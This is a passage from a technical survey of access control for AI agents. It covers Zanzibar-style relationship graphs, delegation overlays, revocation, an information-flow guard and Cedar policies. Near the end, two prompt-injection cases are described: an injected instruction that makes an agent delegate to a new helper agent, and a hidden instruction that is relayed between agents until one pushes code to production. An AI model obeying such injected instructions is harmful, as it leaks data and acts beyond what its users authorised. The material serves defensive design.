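Alice can still view the report, since nobody has blocked her. Then an administrator adds the tuple `doc:report#blocked@user:alice`. The path through the folder and the group still exists, so the first part of the rule holds, but the second part now excludes her and the check returns false. Her colleagues in sales keep their access. In a similar example from OpenFGA, blocking a user called Carl leaves Becky's access intact.

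The placement of the parentheses determines which access a block removes. If the rule were `[user] or editor or (viewer from parent but not blocked)`, blocking Alice would remove only the access she inherits from the folder. Once she owned the report again, she would count as an editor and have access despite the block.

Exclusion also means that losing a tuple can give someone access. Without exclusion, adding a tuple can only give access and losing one can only take it away. But if an administrator deletes Alice's "blocked" tuple by mistake, or a data import omits it, she can open the report. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies here, because a missing exclusion doesn't cause a refusal that would alert anyone to the mistake.

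The graph can contain loops because groups can contain other groups. For example, someone might make marketing a member of sales when sales is already a member of marketing. An evaluator that doesn't check for loops would follow this one forever. Membership is still well defined, because a person belongs to a group only if a finite chain of tuples leads from the group to that person. The evaluator can therefore abandon any branch that returns to a userset it is already examining.

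This repair fails when a loop passes through an exclusion. Suppose documents can be parents of other documents, under the rule `viewer: [user] but not viewer from parent`. The report and its appendix are each other's parents, and each has a tuple naming Alice as a viewer. She may then view the report exactly when she may not view the appendix, but the policy doesn't determine which of the two she may view. If the report were its own parent, Alice could view it exactly when she could not, so no answer would be consistent.

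Ibrahim and Li therefore adopt the usual requirement that the graph be acyclic. Every chain of checks then ends at stored tuples, which makes the policy well-founded and gives each check exactly one answer. A weaker condition, that no userset depends on itself through an exclusion, would also be enough. Inspecting the rules may not be enough to establish either condition. For example, a rule that lets folders inherit from parent folders legitimately refers to itself, and whether it causes a loop depends on the tuples people add later.

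### Finding everything a principal can see

To search the company's files for material on the third quarter, Planner needs a list of the files Alice can see. Producing that list takes a reverse query, which starts from the principal, Alice, and may have to pass through all of her groups and every folder those groups can open, down to each document inside. A single check starts from one object, and Zanzibar can fetch the relevant tuples quickly because it stores them in order of object.

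One approach is to find matching documents first and then check permission for each one. This works well for a page of search results. A typical search needs tens to hundreds of checks, according to Pang and colleagues. The approach works badly for a complete list, because checking a million documents one after another at 3 milliseconds each would take 50 minutes.

The alternative is to compute some of the answers in advance. For groups with deep nesting, Zanzibar has an index called Leopard, which keeps two kinds of list. One contains the groups that a user U belongs to directly, and the other contains the groups nested at any depth inside a group G. U is a member of G if the lists have a group in common:

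```
MEMBER2GROUP(U) ∩ GROUP2GROUP(G) ≠ ∅
```

The number of lookups depends on the shorter list, so the test is fast even when the nesting is deep. In exchange, adding or deleting one tuple may require tens of thousands of index updates, because a change near the top of a hierarchy affects everything below it.

Applications can also build their own search indexes. Zanzibar provides a feed of changes to tuples and an operation called Expand, which returns the full tree of users and groups with a given relation to an object. Exclusions complicate these indexes because following arrows backwards from Alice finds every document with a path to her, including the report she is blocked from. The system therefore has to test exclusions separately.

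An auditor who wants to know who has access needs Expand, which applies the rewrite rules. Reading only the stored tuples can miss people who have access. In the example, a request for the report's viewer tuples would return nothing, although everyone in sales can view the report.

### Conditions on tuples

Zanzibar's tuples are either present or absent. Ibrahim and Li chose OpenFGA for their work on agents because it also allows conditions, which the system tests at each check. Suppose Dan joins sales for one project that ends on 31 October. His membership tuple can carry the condition "the current time is before the deadline". The tuple stores the deadline, and the request supplies the current time. The evaluator includes the arrow from sales to Dan in the graph until the deadline and ignores it afterwards.

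With conditions, a userset becomes Users(o, ℓ, ctx), where ctx stands for the facts that accompany a request, such as the time or the network it came from. The six operations stay the same. A condition only determines whether one direct tuple counts, so access can expire without anyone deleting the tuple.

This approach has two drawbacks. As with attributes, the facts in the request need a reliable source, so the enforcement point should take the time from a trusted clock and never from text the model wrote. Lists of accessible documents also become harder to prepare in advance, because Dan's list at noon on 31 October may differ from his list at midnight even if no tuple has changed.

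### The new enemy problem

A large service keeps copies of its tuples in many places, and some copies lag behind. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem, and their two examples also apply to Alice's task.

In the first, Alice removes Dan from the Q3 folder and then asks Planner to move a new document into it. If a check reflects the move but not the earlier removal, Dan can open the new document. In the second, Alice removes Dan from the report's viewers and then asks Planner to add a paragraph about planned redundancies. If the check uses a copy of the tuples from before the removal, Dan can read the new paragraph. In both cases, Dan can see content that was added after he lost access.

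Zanzibar prevents the first error by giving every change a later timestamp than the changes that led to it, and by evaluating each entire check against the tuples as they stood at a single time. This order must hold even when something Zanzibar can't detect, such as Alice's instruction to Planner, links two changes. The timestamps come from Spanner, Google's worldwide database.

For the second error, Zanzibar relies on tokens that Google calls zookies. When Planner saves the new paragraph, the document service first makes a special check against the latest tuples to confirm that the change is allowed. The reply contains a zookie, which encodes the time of that check, and the service stores it alongside the new version of the report. When Dan later tries to open the report, the service sends the zookie with its request, and Zanzibar must use tuples at least as recent as that time:

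```
time of Dan's removal  <  time in the zookie  ≤  time of the tuples in the check
```

The check therefore reflects the removal. A zookie only limits how old the tuples may be, so Zanzibar can usually answer from a nearby copy. Requiring the latest tuples would also work, but every check would have to wait for distant data centres to agree.

For a short time after his removal, Dan may still be able to open the earlier version of the report, which has an older zookie. A client that needs a removal to take effect immediately can use the token from the removal in later checks. The protection also depends on services storing zookies and sending them back. If an agent platform copies documents into its own search index without their zookies, checks on those copies lose the guarantee.

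### Zanzibar's published scale

The paper's measurements date from 2018 and 2019:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| **Relation tuples** | more than 2 trillion, in close to 100 terabytes |
| **Requests of all kinds** | more than 10 million per second |
| **Checks at peak** | about 4.2 million per second |
| **Writes at peak** | about 25,000 per second |
| **Time per check, median** | about 3 milliseconds at peak |
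| **Time per check, 95th percentile** | about 11 milliseconds at peak |
| **Time per check, 99.9th percentile** | about 93 milliseconds at peak |
| **Availability** | above 99.999% over three years |

The paper's abstract reports a 95th-percentile latency under 10 milliseconds, slightly better than the peak in the week of data that the paper covers in detail. These times are for checks whose zookies were more than 10 seconds old, which Zanzibar can usually answer locally. Checks on newer content were slower but about a hundred times rarer. Google measured all of this on its own servers, with more than 10,000 machines and copies of the data in over 30 locations, so the results say little about how OpenFGA or SpiceDB would perform on a company's single database.

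### What usersets cannot express about a single access

All six operations produce sets of principals, and a check tests whether one principal is in the resulting set. Some ordinary conditions on a single access don't fit that form.

One is a count. Suppose Reader may open the report only if two of its three approvers agree. If each approver has a separate relation containing the principals that person has cleared, the rule can list the pairs:

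```
(ok_1 and ok_2) or (ok_1 and ok_3) or (ok_2 and ok_3)
```

This works for three approvers, but "five of ten" would need 252 combinations, and nothing stops an administrator from giving one person two of the places. With a single "approver" relation, the algebra can establish that an approver exists but not that there are two. If a report has one approver, Eve, and we add a second, Finn, with exactly the same relationships as Eve, every operation that follows an arrow to Finn collects the same principals it already collected through Eve, so the answer for Reader can't change.

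The hybrid logic of Bruns and colleagues can count, because it can name a node and return to it. On a graph that includes documents, the condition for at least two approvals would be:

```
↓x ⟨approved-by⟩ ↓y @x ⟨approved-by⟩ ¬y
```

The formula labels the document x, moves to someone who approved it and labels that person y, then returns to x and requires an approver other than y. An earlier logic expressed counts by trying every way to split the graph in two, which takes exponential time. Bruns and colleagues state that evaluating a formula in their logic takes time proportional to the size of the graph and of the formula if the evaluator saves intermediate results. That seems optimistic for counting formulas, because their saved results are valid only for a particular choice of y, though the extra work for two approvers would be small.

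Comparisons between attribute values are a second gap, though some can be turned into relationships. "The reader is in the same department as the document" becomes `member from department` if every department is an object in the graph, and a few clearance levels can become nested groups. Prices, dates and free text have too many possible values for this. Conditions on tuples help when one value is in the tuple and the other is in the request, but they can't fetch a value from elsewhere in the graph.

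*Efficient and Extensible Policy Mining for Relationship-Based Access Control* (Bui, Stoller and Le, 2019) uses a language called ORAL that can compare the requester's attributes directly with the resource's. It follows one path of attributes from the requester and another from the resource, then tests whether the resulting values are equal, whether one belongs to the other, or whether one set contains the other. For example, the rule `subject.specialties ∋ resource.topic` requires the document's topic to be among the reader's specialities. The paper's operators don't include "less than", so a spending limit still needs a condition or a policy language, the alternative design that computes decisions from rules over attributes.

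Third, Zanzibar's rules can't depend on the order of events. Tuples describe current relationships, and although Zanzibar records when each tuple was written, the rules can't refer to those times. For example, a "viewer" rule can require an approval, but it can't require that the approval came after the last edit.

In *Relational Abstraction in Community-Based Secure Collaboration*, Fong, Mehregan and Krishnan (2013) add operators that let policies refer to the graph's past states. One example policy bars programmers from testing a module if they have contributed code to it. *A Datalog Framework for Modeling Relationship-based Access Control Policies* provides a common language for hybrid-logic formulas and for rules that describe paths by patterns of labels, and it also covers policies about time.

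Keeping the entire history would take a lot of resources, so Fong and colleagues record relevant past events as extra arrows in the current graph. When the programmer contributes code, the system adds a "has contributed" arrow from her to the module, and later checks need only that arrow. The same method can work for the approval if the document service deletes all "approved" tuples whenever someone edits the report, because any that remain must be newer than the last edit. An ordinary ReBAC check can then enforce the rule, as long as the service makes the deletion and the edit take effect together.

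## Adding agents and delegations to the relationship graph

The tuples in the company's graph so far describe people, groups and documents. They show that Alice may view the Q3 report, but Planner doesn't appear in them, so a check on Planner fails. An administrator could list Planner among the report's viewers, but that tuple would outlast the task and have no link to Alice. Ibrahim and Li instead store the delegation itself in the graph and derive Planner's permissions from it. They call their extra types and rules an overlay because they extend a company's existing rules without removing any.

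### The overlay's types and rules

The overlay adds three types of object. An agent is a principal of its own, separate from any user. A session is one running instance of an agent. A scope is a part of the organisation's resources, such as a department or a project, and has nothing to do with the OAuth labels of the same name. A relation called `delegatee` points from a user or an agent to the agent that may act for it. With shorter names, and with only the rules for viewing a document, the schema is roughly:

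```
type user
    define delegatee: [agent]
    define can_act:   delegatee or can_act from delegatee
type agent
    define delegatee: [agent]
    define can_act:   delegatee or can_act from delegatee
type session
    define actor:     [agent]
type scope
    define parent:    [scope]
    define holder:    [session]
    define agents:    actor from holder or agents from parent
type doc
    define in_scope:  [scope]
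    define viewer:    [user]
    define active:    agents from in_scope
    define delegated: can_act from viewer
    define can_view:  viewer or (active and delegated)
```

The relation `can_act` is the transitive closure of `delegatee`. For Alice, it contains every agent she delegated to, every agent those agents delegated to, and so on. Only agents can be delegatees, so a chain that starts with Alice never leads to another person.

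Scopes form a hierarchy, and an agent with a session in one scope counts as active in every scope below it. A session in a department's scope therefore covers all the department's projects.

The main rule, in the last line, is that an agent may view a document only if it has a session in the document's scope (or a scope above it) and a chain of delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view the document. Ibrahim and Li apply the same rule to folders, where people and their agents both inherit access from parent folders. A document shared with the whole sales group needs one more rule, because the document's arrow leads to the group but the delegations start from its members.

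### Reader's access before and after noon

Alice's task needs two scopes, one for the Q3 material and one inside it for the draft that Reader will review. Alice delegates to Planner until noon, and Planner delegates to Reader:

```
doc:report#viewer@user:alice
doc:report#in_scope@scope:q3
doc:draft#viewer@user:alice
doc:draft#in_scope@scope:review
scope:review#parent@scope:q3

user:alice#delegatee@agent:planner       (until 12:00)
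agent:planner#delegatee@agent:reader

session:s1#actor@agent:planner
scope:q3#holder@session:s1
session:s2#actor@agent:reader
scope:review#holder@session:s2
```

At 10:15 Reader asks to open the draft, and the evaluator computes Check(reader, can_view, doc:draft):

1. The draft's only viewer is Alice, so Reader has no access as a person would.
2. The draft is in the review scope. Session s2 is in that scope and belongs to Reader, so Reader is active there.
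3. Alice may view the draft. Her delegation leads to Planner, and Planner's leads to Reader.
4. Both conditions hold, so the check returns true.

If Reader asks for the report instead, the chain from Alice still reaches it, but the check returns false because the report is in the Q3 scope and Reader's session is one level below it. Planner's session is in the Q3 scope, so Planner can view both documents.

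At 12:01 the condition on Alice's delegation to Planner no longer holds, so the chain in step 3 breaks at its first link. Planner and Reader both lose access to the draft the next time their access is checked. Alice keeps her own access. Planner's delegation to Reader had no deadline, so it remains in the graph. If Alice delegates to Planner again on Monday and session s2 still exists, Reader regains access without any new decision about Reader.

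### Six kinds of delegation

Ibrahim and Li take their idea of delegation from contract law, where one party transfers a duty to another under stated terms, and distinguish six kinds:

| Kind | Meaning | How the schema expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Full** | the agent may do whatever its delegator may | a plain `delegatee` tuple and a session in a high enough scope |
| **Scoped** | the agent may use only some resources or actions | scopes limit resources, but limits on actions need additions |
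| **Conditional** | the delegation holds only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network | a condition on the tuple |
| **Temporal** | the delegation has a start or end time | a condition on the tuple |
| **Depth-bounded** | agents may pass it on at most K times | an extra relation for each level |
| **Group** | n of m people must approve | a trusted component counts approvals before anyone adds the tuple |

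`delegatee` doesn't record an action, so it only partly supports scoped delegation. If the overlay also handles editing, the chain that lets Planner view the report also lets Planner edit it, since Alice is allowed to do both. Enforcing Alice's "read only" limit would require separate relations for viewing and editing, or a condition that checks the requested action.

A depth bound replaces the unlimited `can_act` with a fixed ladder of relations on both users and agents:

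```
define act_0: delegatee
define act_1: delegatee or act_0 from delegatee
define act_2: delegatee or act_1 from delegatee
```

With `act_0` in the document rule, Planner can't pass on Alice's authority. With `act_1`, it can delegate to Reader, but Reader can't delegate further. The document rule sets the same limit for everyone, so a user who wants a different limit needs a separate relation. Userset operations can't count, so Ibrahim and Li leave the count for group approval to a component outside the graph.

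### What the proofs guarantee

Ibrahim and Li prove two results about any schema they extend in this way. One is that the extension doesn't change people's permissions, so a person may view a document under the extended rules exactly when they could under the original ones. The extended rule keeps the original set of permitted viewers and adds only agents. The proof therefore requires that agents be distinct from all existing principals, that the overlay's names be new, and that the overlay add only its own kinds of tuple. It would not cover a company that had already registered Planner as an ordinary user.

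The other result is that every agent permission has a human root. If agent a may view document o, there is some person u for whom three things hold:

```
u could view o under the original rules
a chain of currently valid delegations leads from u to a
a has a session in the scope of o or in a scope above it
```

This depends on every chain starting from a person who has the original permission, as the proof requires. Suppose the company's rule is "viewer but not blocked", and an administrator has blocked Alice from the report. If the overlay collects delegates from the plain viewer tuples, Planner can still read the report even though Alice can't. A general template in the paper's appendix gathers the delegates of viewers, owners and editors together. That works for viewing, but using it for editing would break the requirement, because a viewer's agent could then edit.

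If people don't inherit access to a confidential subfolder from its parent folder, agents must not inherit it through the overlay either. The combined graph must also satisfy the engine's usual rules against loops. When these assumptions hold, an agent loses access at its next check once no person satisfies all three conditions for it.

When an agent serves several people, the "some person" in the theorem may not be the one making the request. Suppose Alice and Dan have both delegated to Planner for the Q3 material, but only Alice may view the staff table. If Dan asks Planner for the salaries, the check on Planner succeeds through Alice's delegation, because a session records which agent is running but not who it is working for. The theorem still holds, but Planner is a confused deputy, using Alice's access to answer Dan. A separate agent identity for each user's Planner would prevent this.

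The theorem doesn't guarantee attenuation either. Conditions accumulate because every condition along a chain must hold, but only the last agent's scope matters. If someone places Reader's session in the scope of the whole company, Reader may view any document there that Alice may view, even those outside Planner's scope. The rule for combining grants would have limited Reader to what Planner could reach. The overlay shows that a graph can store delegation chains, but Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of shrinking scopes to future work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) concludes more broadly that graphs like Zanzibar suit stable structures such as hierarchies and group memberships. It says they should supply each principal's base permissions, while a separate calculation should limit the chains that agents build as they work.

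### The cost of longer checks

Ibrahim and Li measured the overlay in OpenFGA on two families of synthetic data. One imitates Google Drive, with nested folders and up to 1,000 users, and the other imitates Slack, with workspaces, channels and up to 1,200 users. Across 13 scenarios, they compared the original graph with the same graph plus agents, sessions, scopes and delegations.

| Measure | Result |
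|---|---|
| **Largest graph** | about 767,000 tuples without the overlay, 786,000 with it |
| **Mean check time, compared with the original** | 1.01 to 2.20 times |
| **Median check time, compared with the original** | 1.00 to 1.32 times |
| **Longest median check time** | under 7 milliseconds |
| **Median time for a write** | 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds |
| **Memory, compared with the original** | 0.95 to 1.20 times |

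In the larger graphs, the mean check time rose much more than the median, so a minority of checks became considerably slower. An agent that makes hundreds of calls will run into some of these slow checks, and the paper doesn't report the high percentiles that would show how slow they are.

The comparison also used different workloads for the two graphs. The original graph handled only checks, while a fifth of the operations on the extended graph were writes, each adding a delegation, a session and a scope membership. Including writes is reasonable because agents constantly change the graph, but the ratios therefore combine the effect of the longer rules with the effect of changing the graph during the test, and do not show how much of the slowdown comes from each.

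All of this ran on a single machine with a laptop processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The test therefore doesn't show how the overlay behaves when thousands of agents make requests at once, or when distant copies of the tuples are out of date. The generated chains had at most two onward delegations, and the writes only added tuples, so the effect of long chains and frequent revocations on speed is still unknown.

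### Permissions that belong to a task

Under the overlay, an agent starts with everything its delegator may do within a scope. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes the opposite arrangement, in which agents start with no permissions and the application writes tuples for each task. The task is itself a principal. For Alice's purchase, the application could write:

```
agent:planner#task@task:17
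tool:buy_dataset#can_call@task:17      (at most 1 call)
```

`can_call` requires the task to have access to the tool and the calling agent to be assigned to the task. The enforcement point sends the caller's identity with the request as a temporary tuple. If Reader tries to use task 17, the check fails. A grant can cover one resource within a tool, such as a single Slack channel. It can also cover every task in a session, as when a user chooses "allow for this session", or every task of an agent, as when a user chooses "always allow".

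Expiry times and call limits are conditions on the tuples. The application has to keep an accurate count of calls, because OpenFGA only compares the limit with the count in the request. If two purchases start together and both requests contain a count of zero, both pass, even if the limit allows only one. For a sub-agent, the application either assigns the same task, with all its permissions, or creates a narrower one.

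The task's permissions have no built-in link to Alice's. If an application also has rules for users, OpenFGA therefore calls for two checks, one on the user and one on the task. The overlay needs only one check because its chains start from Alice's current permissions. But task grants can name individual tools, which matters for outside services. OpenFGA's *Authorization for Agents* notes that a company can't change the permission system inside such a service, so it has to restrict the tools and resources an agent reaches through it.

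Small differences in a task model can weaken it. Auth0, which sells a managed service for relationship-based permissions, describes a model in *Intent, Not Just Permissions* that records which user started each task but doesn't use that fact in its rule for calling tools. Unless the application checks it separately, an agent may run a task that someone else started. Auth0's rule also checks whether the agent may use the tool, while OpenFGA's checks whether the task may. If Planner has one task that may send mail and another that may only read files, Auth0's rule lets Planner send mail during both.

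The application must also delete a task's tuples when the task ends. Auth0 points out that the permissions remain if that deletion fails. An expiry condition written at the start avoids this.

### Revoking one path among several

Delegations in a graph can meet as well as branch. Suppose Dan has an agent called Editor that also sends work to Reader, and Reader passes some of it to Translator, an agent run by Bo's company:

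```
Alice → Planner → Reader → Translator
Dan   → Editor  → Reader
```

If Planner's delegation to Reader ends, it isn't obvious which agents should stop. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer this for systems where any one valid path is enough. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that some path in graph G connects to a trusted starting point. Removing a delegation e should revoke

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
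```

which contains exactly the agents whose every path used e. Here the set is empty, because Reader and Translator still have a path through Editor. A system that cuts off everything below the removed delegation would stop both and interrupt Dan's work. If Editor didn't exist, both should lose access, but a system that searches only Alice's company would miss Translator.

The effects of simultaneous revocations must be calculated together. Removing either Planner's or Editor's delegation alone revokes no agents, but removing both leaves Reader and Translator with no path. A program that calculates each removal separately and combines the results would therefore miss both agents. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sets of revocations.

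Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, an agent had more than one delegator. Across 1,960 single withdrawals, cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the correct set 35.7% of the time, and searching only one organisation did so 49.0% of the time. The team designed these workloads, so the figures show that the errors occur in working software, but not how often companies would encounter them.

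An overlay check already follows Liu and colleagues' rule because each check searches for a surviving path. VERA is for services in different organisations that can't all query one graph. These services receive signed delegations and revocations and verify the result themselves. Each agent's operator signs a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. Without that list, someone could hide Editor's delegation and make Reader appear to have lost its authority. Verifying a proof took a median of 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000, but a service does this when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call.

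The definition doesn't fit a policy under which Reader needs both Planner's and Editor's approval, because removing either approval should stop Reader. It also treats an agent as either authorised or not. After Planner's withdrawal, Reader should keep access to Dan's documents but lose access to Alice's draft, so the calculation has to run separately for each permission. VERA relies on other software to deliver revocations, and a service that hasn't received one will continue to accept Reader. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) keeps the alternative-path rule but requires a running agent to switch explicitly to a path that doesn't use the withdrawn grant.

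### A graph that grows with the agent's actions

Delegation tuples record who may act for whom, but not what an agent has already done. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build a different graph, with nodes for the data an agent reads, the tools it calls and the places it can send things. They collected the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and found that 90% of the projects had rules about the order of actions, such as running the tests before committing code.

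FAVA starts with a language model, which turns the task description into a structured list of resources, actions, requirements and destinations, and links each item to the text that supports it. Ordinary software converts the list into a graph. Before each action with an effect, a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true, tests the graph against the policy. Two of its rules could be:

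```
no node may both carry the label "secret" and have permission to send
committing code requires an earlier node that records passed tests
```

Labels travel along the arrows for data. When Planner has read only the Q3 report, the solver may allow an email to Bo. If Planner then reads the staff table and uses it in the summary, FAVA adds a node labelled "secret" for the table and an arrow from it to the summary. The solver now refuses the same email and returns the path from the table to Bo as the reason. FAVA keeps these facts for the whole run, so further reading can't make a refused email acceptable. An approved step that removes the salaries can, but model output stating that the text is only a summary doesn't count as such a step.

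In a test of 801 cases, FAVA made the correct decision in 90.5%. It blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked and allowed 57.7% of the harmless ones. The results for the separate test sets are less encouraging. The last column, computed from the published counts, gives the score of a guard that refuses everything:

| Test set | Harmless actions allowed | FAVA's correct decisions | Refusing everything |
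|---|---|---|---|
| **OctoBench** | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| **OpenAgentSafety** | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| **ActPlane, public cases** | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| **ActPlane, traces** | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

On the two large sets of tasks written in natural language, FAVA did no better than a guard that refuses everything. Most of the harmless actions it allowed came from the traces, where the benchmark supplied the evidence and FAVA attached it to the violating steps. The solver takes a median of 0.845 milliseconds per check, and Zhang and colleagues show that it can't approve a forbidden flow that appears in the graph. The language model takes about 19 seconds on average to build the initial graph, and the errors they describe come from this step. In one case, the model missed a repository's rules about tests and exports, so the solver had no such rules to check and allowed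 the action.

### Who writes the graph

The proofs about the overlay take the tuples in the graph as given. In Ibrahim and Li's architecture, a component called the relations writer adds and removes tuples after it verifies tokens and reports from other trusted systems. If the writer accepts a false statement, later checks can give the wrong result even when they are carried out correctly.

Suppose the Q3 report contains an injected instruction for Planner to bring in an agent called Helper. Planner is allowed to delegate further, so the writer receives a genuine request from Planner and adds the tuple. If the writer also opens a session for Helper in the Q3 scope at Planner's request, Helper is allowed to read the report. The chain starts with Alice and every link is valid, so both theorems hold. Signatures like VERA's would prove which organisation issued the delegation, but not that Alice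 wanted it. A depth bound would stop the chain at Planner. The writer could also accept scopes only from components that don't read untrusted text.

Even accurate tuples control only who may open a resource, not what happens to its contents. If Planner copies the salaries from the staff table into the draft, Reader can see them, and they stay in the draft after Planner's delegation ends at noon. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists material combined from several permitted sources as one of the things Zanzibar-style graphs don't natively address.

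Instructions can travel the same way. In Ibrahim and Li's example of a coding assistant, a design document contains a hidden instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The agent that reads the document can't do this because it has no access to the repository. But it may repeat the instruction in its report to the coordinating agent, which may pass the request to a third agent that has permission to push code. Each agent then acts within its own delegation, and the graph has no arrow from the document to the push.

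## Rules over attributes and tool-call arguments

Alice's $100 limit applies to an amount that isn't set until Planner proposes a purchase, so the system has to check the arguments of that call.

*Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) defines policies of this kind in general terms. A condition is a test that is true or false for each request, such as "the price is at most $100" or a check on a relationship graph. A rule has one or more conditions and an effect, permit or deny, and applies when all its conditions hold. A policy is a list of rules with a default decision for requests to which no rule applies and a conflict strategy for requests to which both permit and deny rules apply. The deny-overrides strategy denies the request if any deny rule applies, permit-overrides permits it if any permit rule applies, and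 first-applicable uses the effect of the first applicable rule in the list.

### Alice's limits in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which also uses it in its own products. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe its design. Cedar denies by default, and its deny rules, which begin with `forbid`, override its permit rules. Alice's limits, plus one company-wide rule, could look like this:

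```
// Rule 1: data sets for at most $100
permit (principal == Agent::"planner", action == Action::"buy", resource)
when { resource is Dataset && context.price_usd <= 100 };

// Rule 2: mail to Bo and nobody else
permit (principal == Agent::"planner", action == Action::"send", resource)
when { ["bo@partner.example"].containsAll(context.recipients) };

// Rule 3: nothing confidential leaves the company
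forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
when { context.external && resource.confidential };
```

The rule covers the principals, actions and resources specified in parentheses, subject to the conditions in braces. A small difference in a condition can change what the rule permits. If rule 2 tested only whether the recipients include Bo, it would also permit a message to Bo and a stranger.

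The evaluator works out which rules are true for a request and then applies a single formula:

```
allow  exactly when  no forbid rule is true  and  at least one permit rule is true
```

Suppose Planner asks to buy a data set for $80. Rule 1 is true, and the other two are false because they concern a different action. The purchase is allowed because a permit rule is true and no forbid rule is. At $120, rule 1 would also be false, so the default would deny the request.

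Planner then asks to send Bo the Q3 report, which the document store labels confidential. Rule 2 applies because Bo is the only recipient, and Rule 3 applies because Bo is outside the company and the report is confidential. Cedar refuses the message, whatever order the rules are in.

A rule can also fail with an error, as rule 3 does when nobody has set the `confidential` attribute on a document. Cedar counts only rules that are true, so it skips rule 3, and rule 2 allows the message to be sent. An error in a forbid rule can therefore allow an action the rule was meant to block, whereas an error in a permit rule can only cause a refusal. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016) presents FACPL, a language modelled on the older industry standard XACML. To make such errors visible, FACPL's evaluator can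 return "indeterminate" as well as "permit", "deny" and "not applicable", and the policy writer chooses how an indeterminate result combines with the others.

Cedar instead has an optional validator that tries to catch these errors before a policy is deployed. It compares each rule with a schema, which lists the application's types of entity and action and their attributes. If the schema marks `confidential` as optional, the validator rejects rule 3 until its author adds a check that the attribute is present. But the repaired rule still treats an unlabelled document as safe to send. A version that follows the principle of fail-safe defaults would forbid external mail unless the document is labelled public.

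### What Cedar gives up, and what its designers proved

A Cedar rule can't loop, call itself or change data. It can test whether an item is in a set or below another item in a hierarchy. It can also add, subtract and compare whole numbers, but multiply them only by a constant. Because of these limits, every evaluation finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the policy.

Rego, a widely used policy language based on Datalog, has fewer restrictions. Policy writers can write their own searches through data and define their own ways of combining decisions. According to Cutler and colleagues, in exchange, evaluation can take exponential time in the worst case, and no program can determine in general whether two Datalog policies are equivalent.

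Cutler's team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language with a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved these properties of the evaluator and the validator:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Forbid overrides permit** | if any forbid rule is true, Cedar denies the request |
| **Default deny** | if no permit rule is true, Cedar denies the request |
| **Explicit allow** | if Cedar allows a request, some permit rule was true |
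| **Sound slicing** | the rules that Cedar skips for speed could not have been true |
| **Sound validation** | a rule that passes the validator always produces an answer |

Slicing matters when a company has thousands of rules. Cedar indexes each rule by the principal and resource it names. For a given request, it retrieves only the rules whose principal and resource each match the request, sit above the match in the hierarchy, or are left unspecified.

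The last guarantee holds only if the stored attributes match the schema and every entity named in the rule or request exists. A validated forbid rule can therefore still fail if a document is missing from the data supplied to Cedar.

The proofs also concern the Lean model, while companies run a separate program written in Rust. The team generates large numbers of random policies and requests and checks that the model and the program give the same answers. This testing has found nearly two dozen bugs. It is good evidence, though not proof, that the program matches the model.

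### Asking a solver about a policy change

Cedar's restrictions also allow a program to translate policies into formulas for a logic solver, which can reason about every possible request at once. Suppose an administrator has two rules that let Planner use the mail actions "send" and "reply", and replaces them with one rule that covers any action `in` a list of the two. Before deploying the new version, the administrator can ask:

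```
Is there any request, with any set of entities, for which
the new policy answers "allow" and the old policy answers "deny"?
```

If the solver finds no request that the new policy permits and the old one denies, the new policy permits nothing extra. Running the same check with the policies swapped then shows whether they are equivalent.

These two versions are equivalent until someone adds a "send in bulk" action and files it under "send". The new rule covers it because `in` includes everything below an action in the hierarchy, while the old rules covered only the exact actions they named. The solver would return the bulk mailing as an example of the difference. Cutler and colleagues tested this kind of mistake in a model of GitHub's permissions by adding an action under the one for writing to a repository. Across three applications, translating and solving took a median of about 45 to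 134 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run on every policy change.

The translation is sound and complete, so the solver neither misses a real difference nor reports one that can't occur. The hierarchy made completeness harder to achieve, because the solver could otherwise use an example in which team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A, and report a difference that depends on this impossible arrangement. Requiring that no entity is ever inside itself would prevent this, but requirements that cover all entities make some questions undecidable. Cedar's translation therefore applies the requirement only to the entities that the policies refer to, which is enough. In 2024, the team had proved this on paper and was still working on a machine-checked proof.

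The solver compares policies with each other or with a stated property. If both versions contain $1,000 where Alice meant $100, the solver finds no difference.

### Timings against OpenFGA and Rego

Cutler and colleagues, all of whom did the work at AWS, also measured how quickly Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego decide requests in three sample applications. Averaged over the sizes tested, Cedar's median time was 28.7 to 35.2 times shorter than OpenFGA's and 42.8 to 80.8 times shorter than Rego's, depending on the application. The results for an imitation of Google Drive, in microseconds, were:

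| | Median, 5 of each entity | Median, 50 of each entity | 99th percentile, 50 of each entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | 4 | 5 | under 10 |
| **OpenFGA** | 89 | 219 | 3,012 |
| **Rego** | 76 | 676 | 1,933 |

The entities were users, groups, documents and folders, so even the larger test was tiny compared with a real company's data. The times exclude fetching the data, which was all in memory already. OpenFGA's developers told the team that its in-memory store is mainly for debugging and that they haven't optimised it.

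The ratios are large, but the differences at the median are less than a millisecond, and an agent's language model usually takes far longer than that to choose the next step. Cedar's evaluator is therefore very unlikely to slow an agent down, though the measurements don't show which complete system would answer faster.

### What it means for one model to be more expressive

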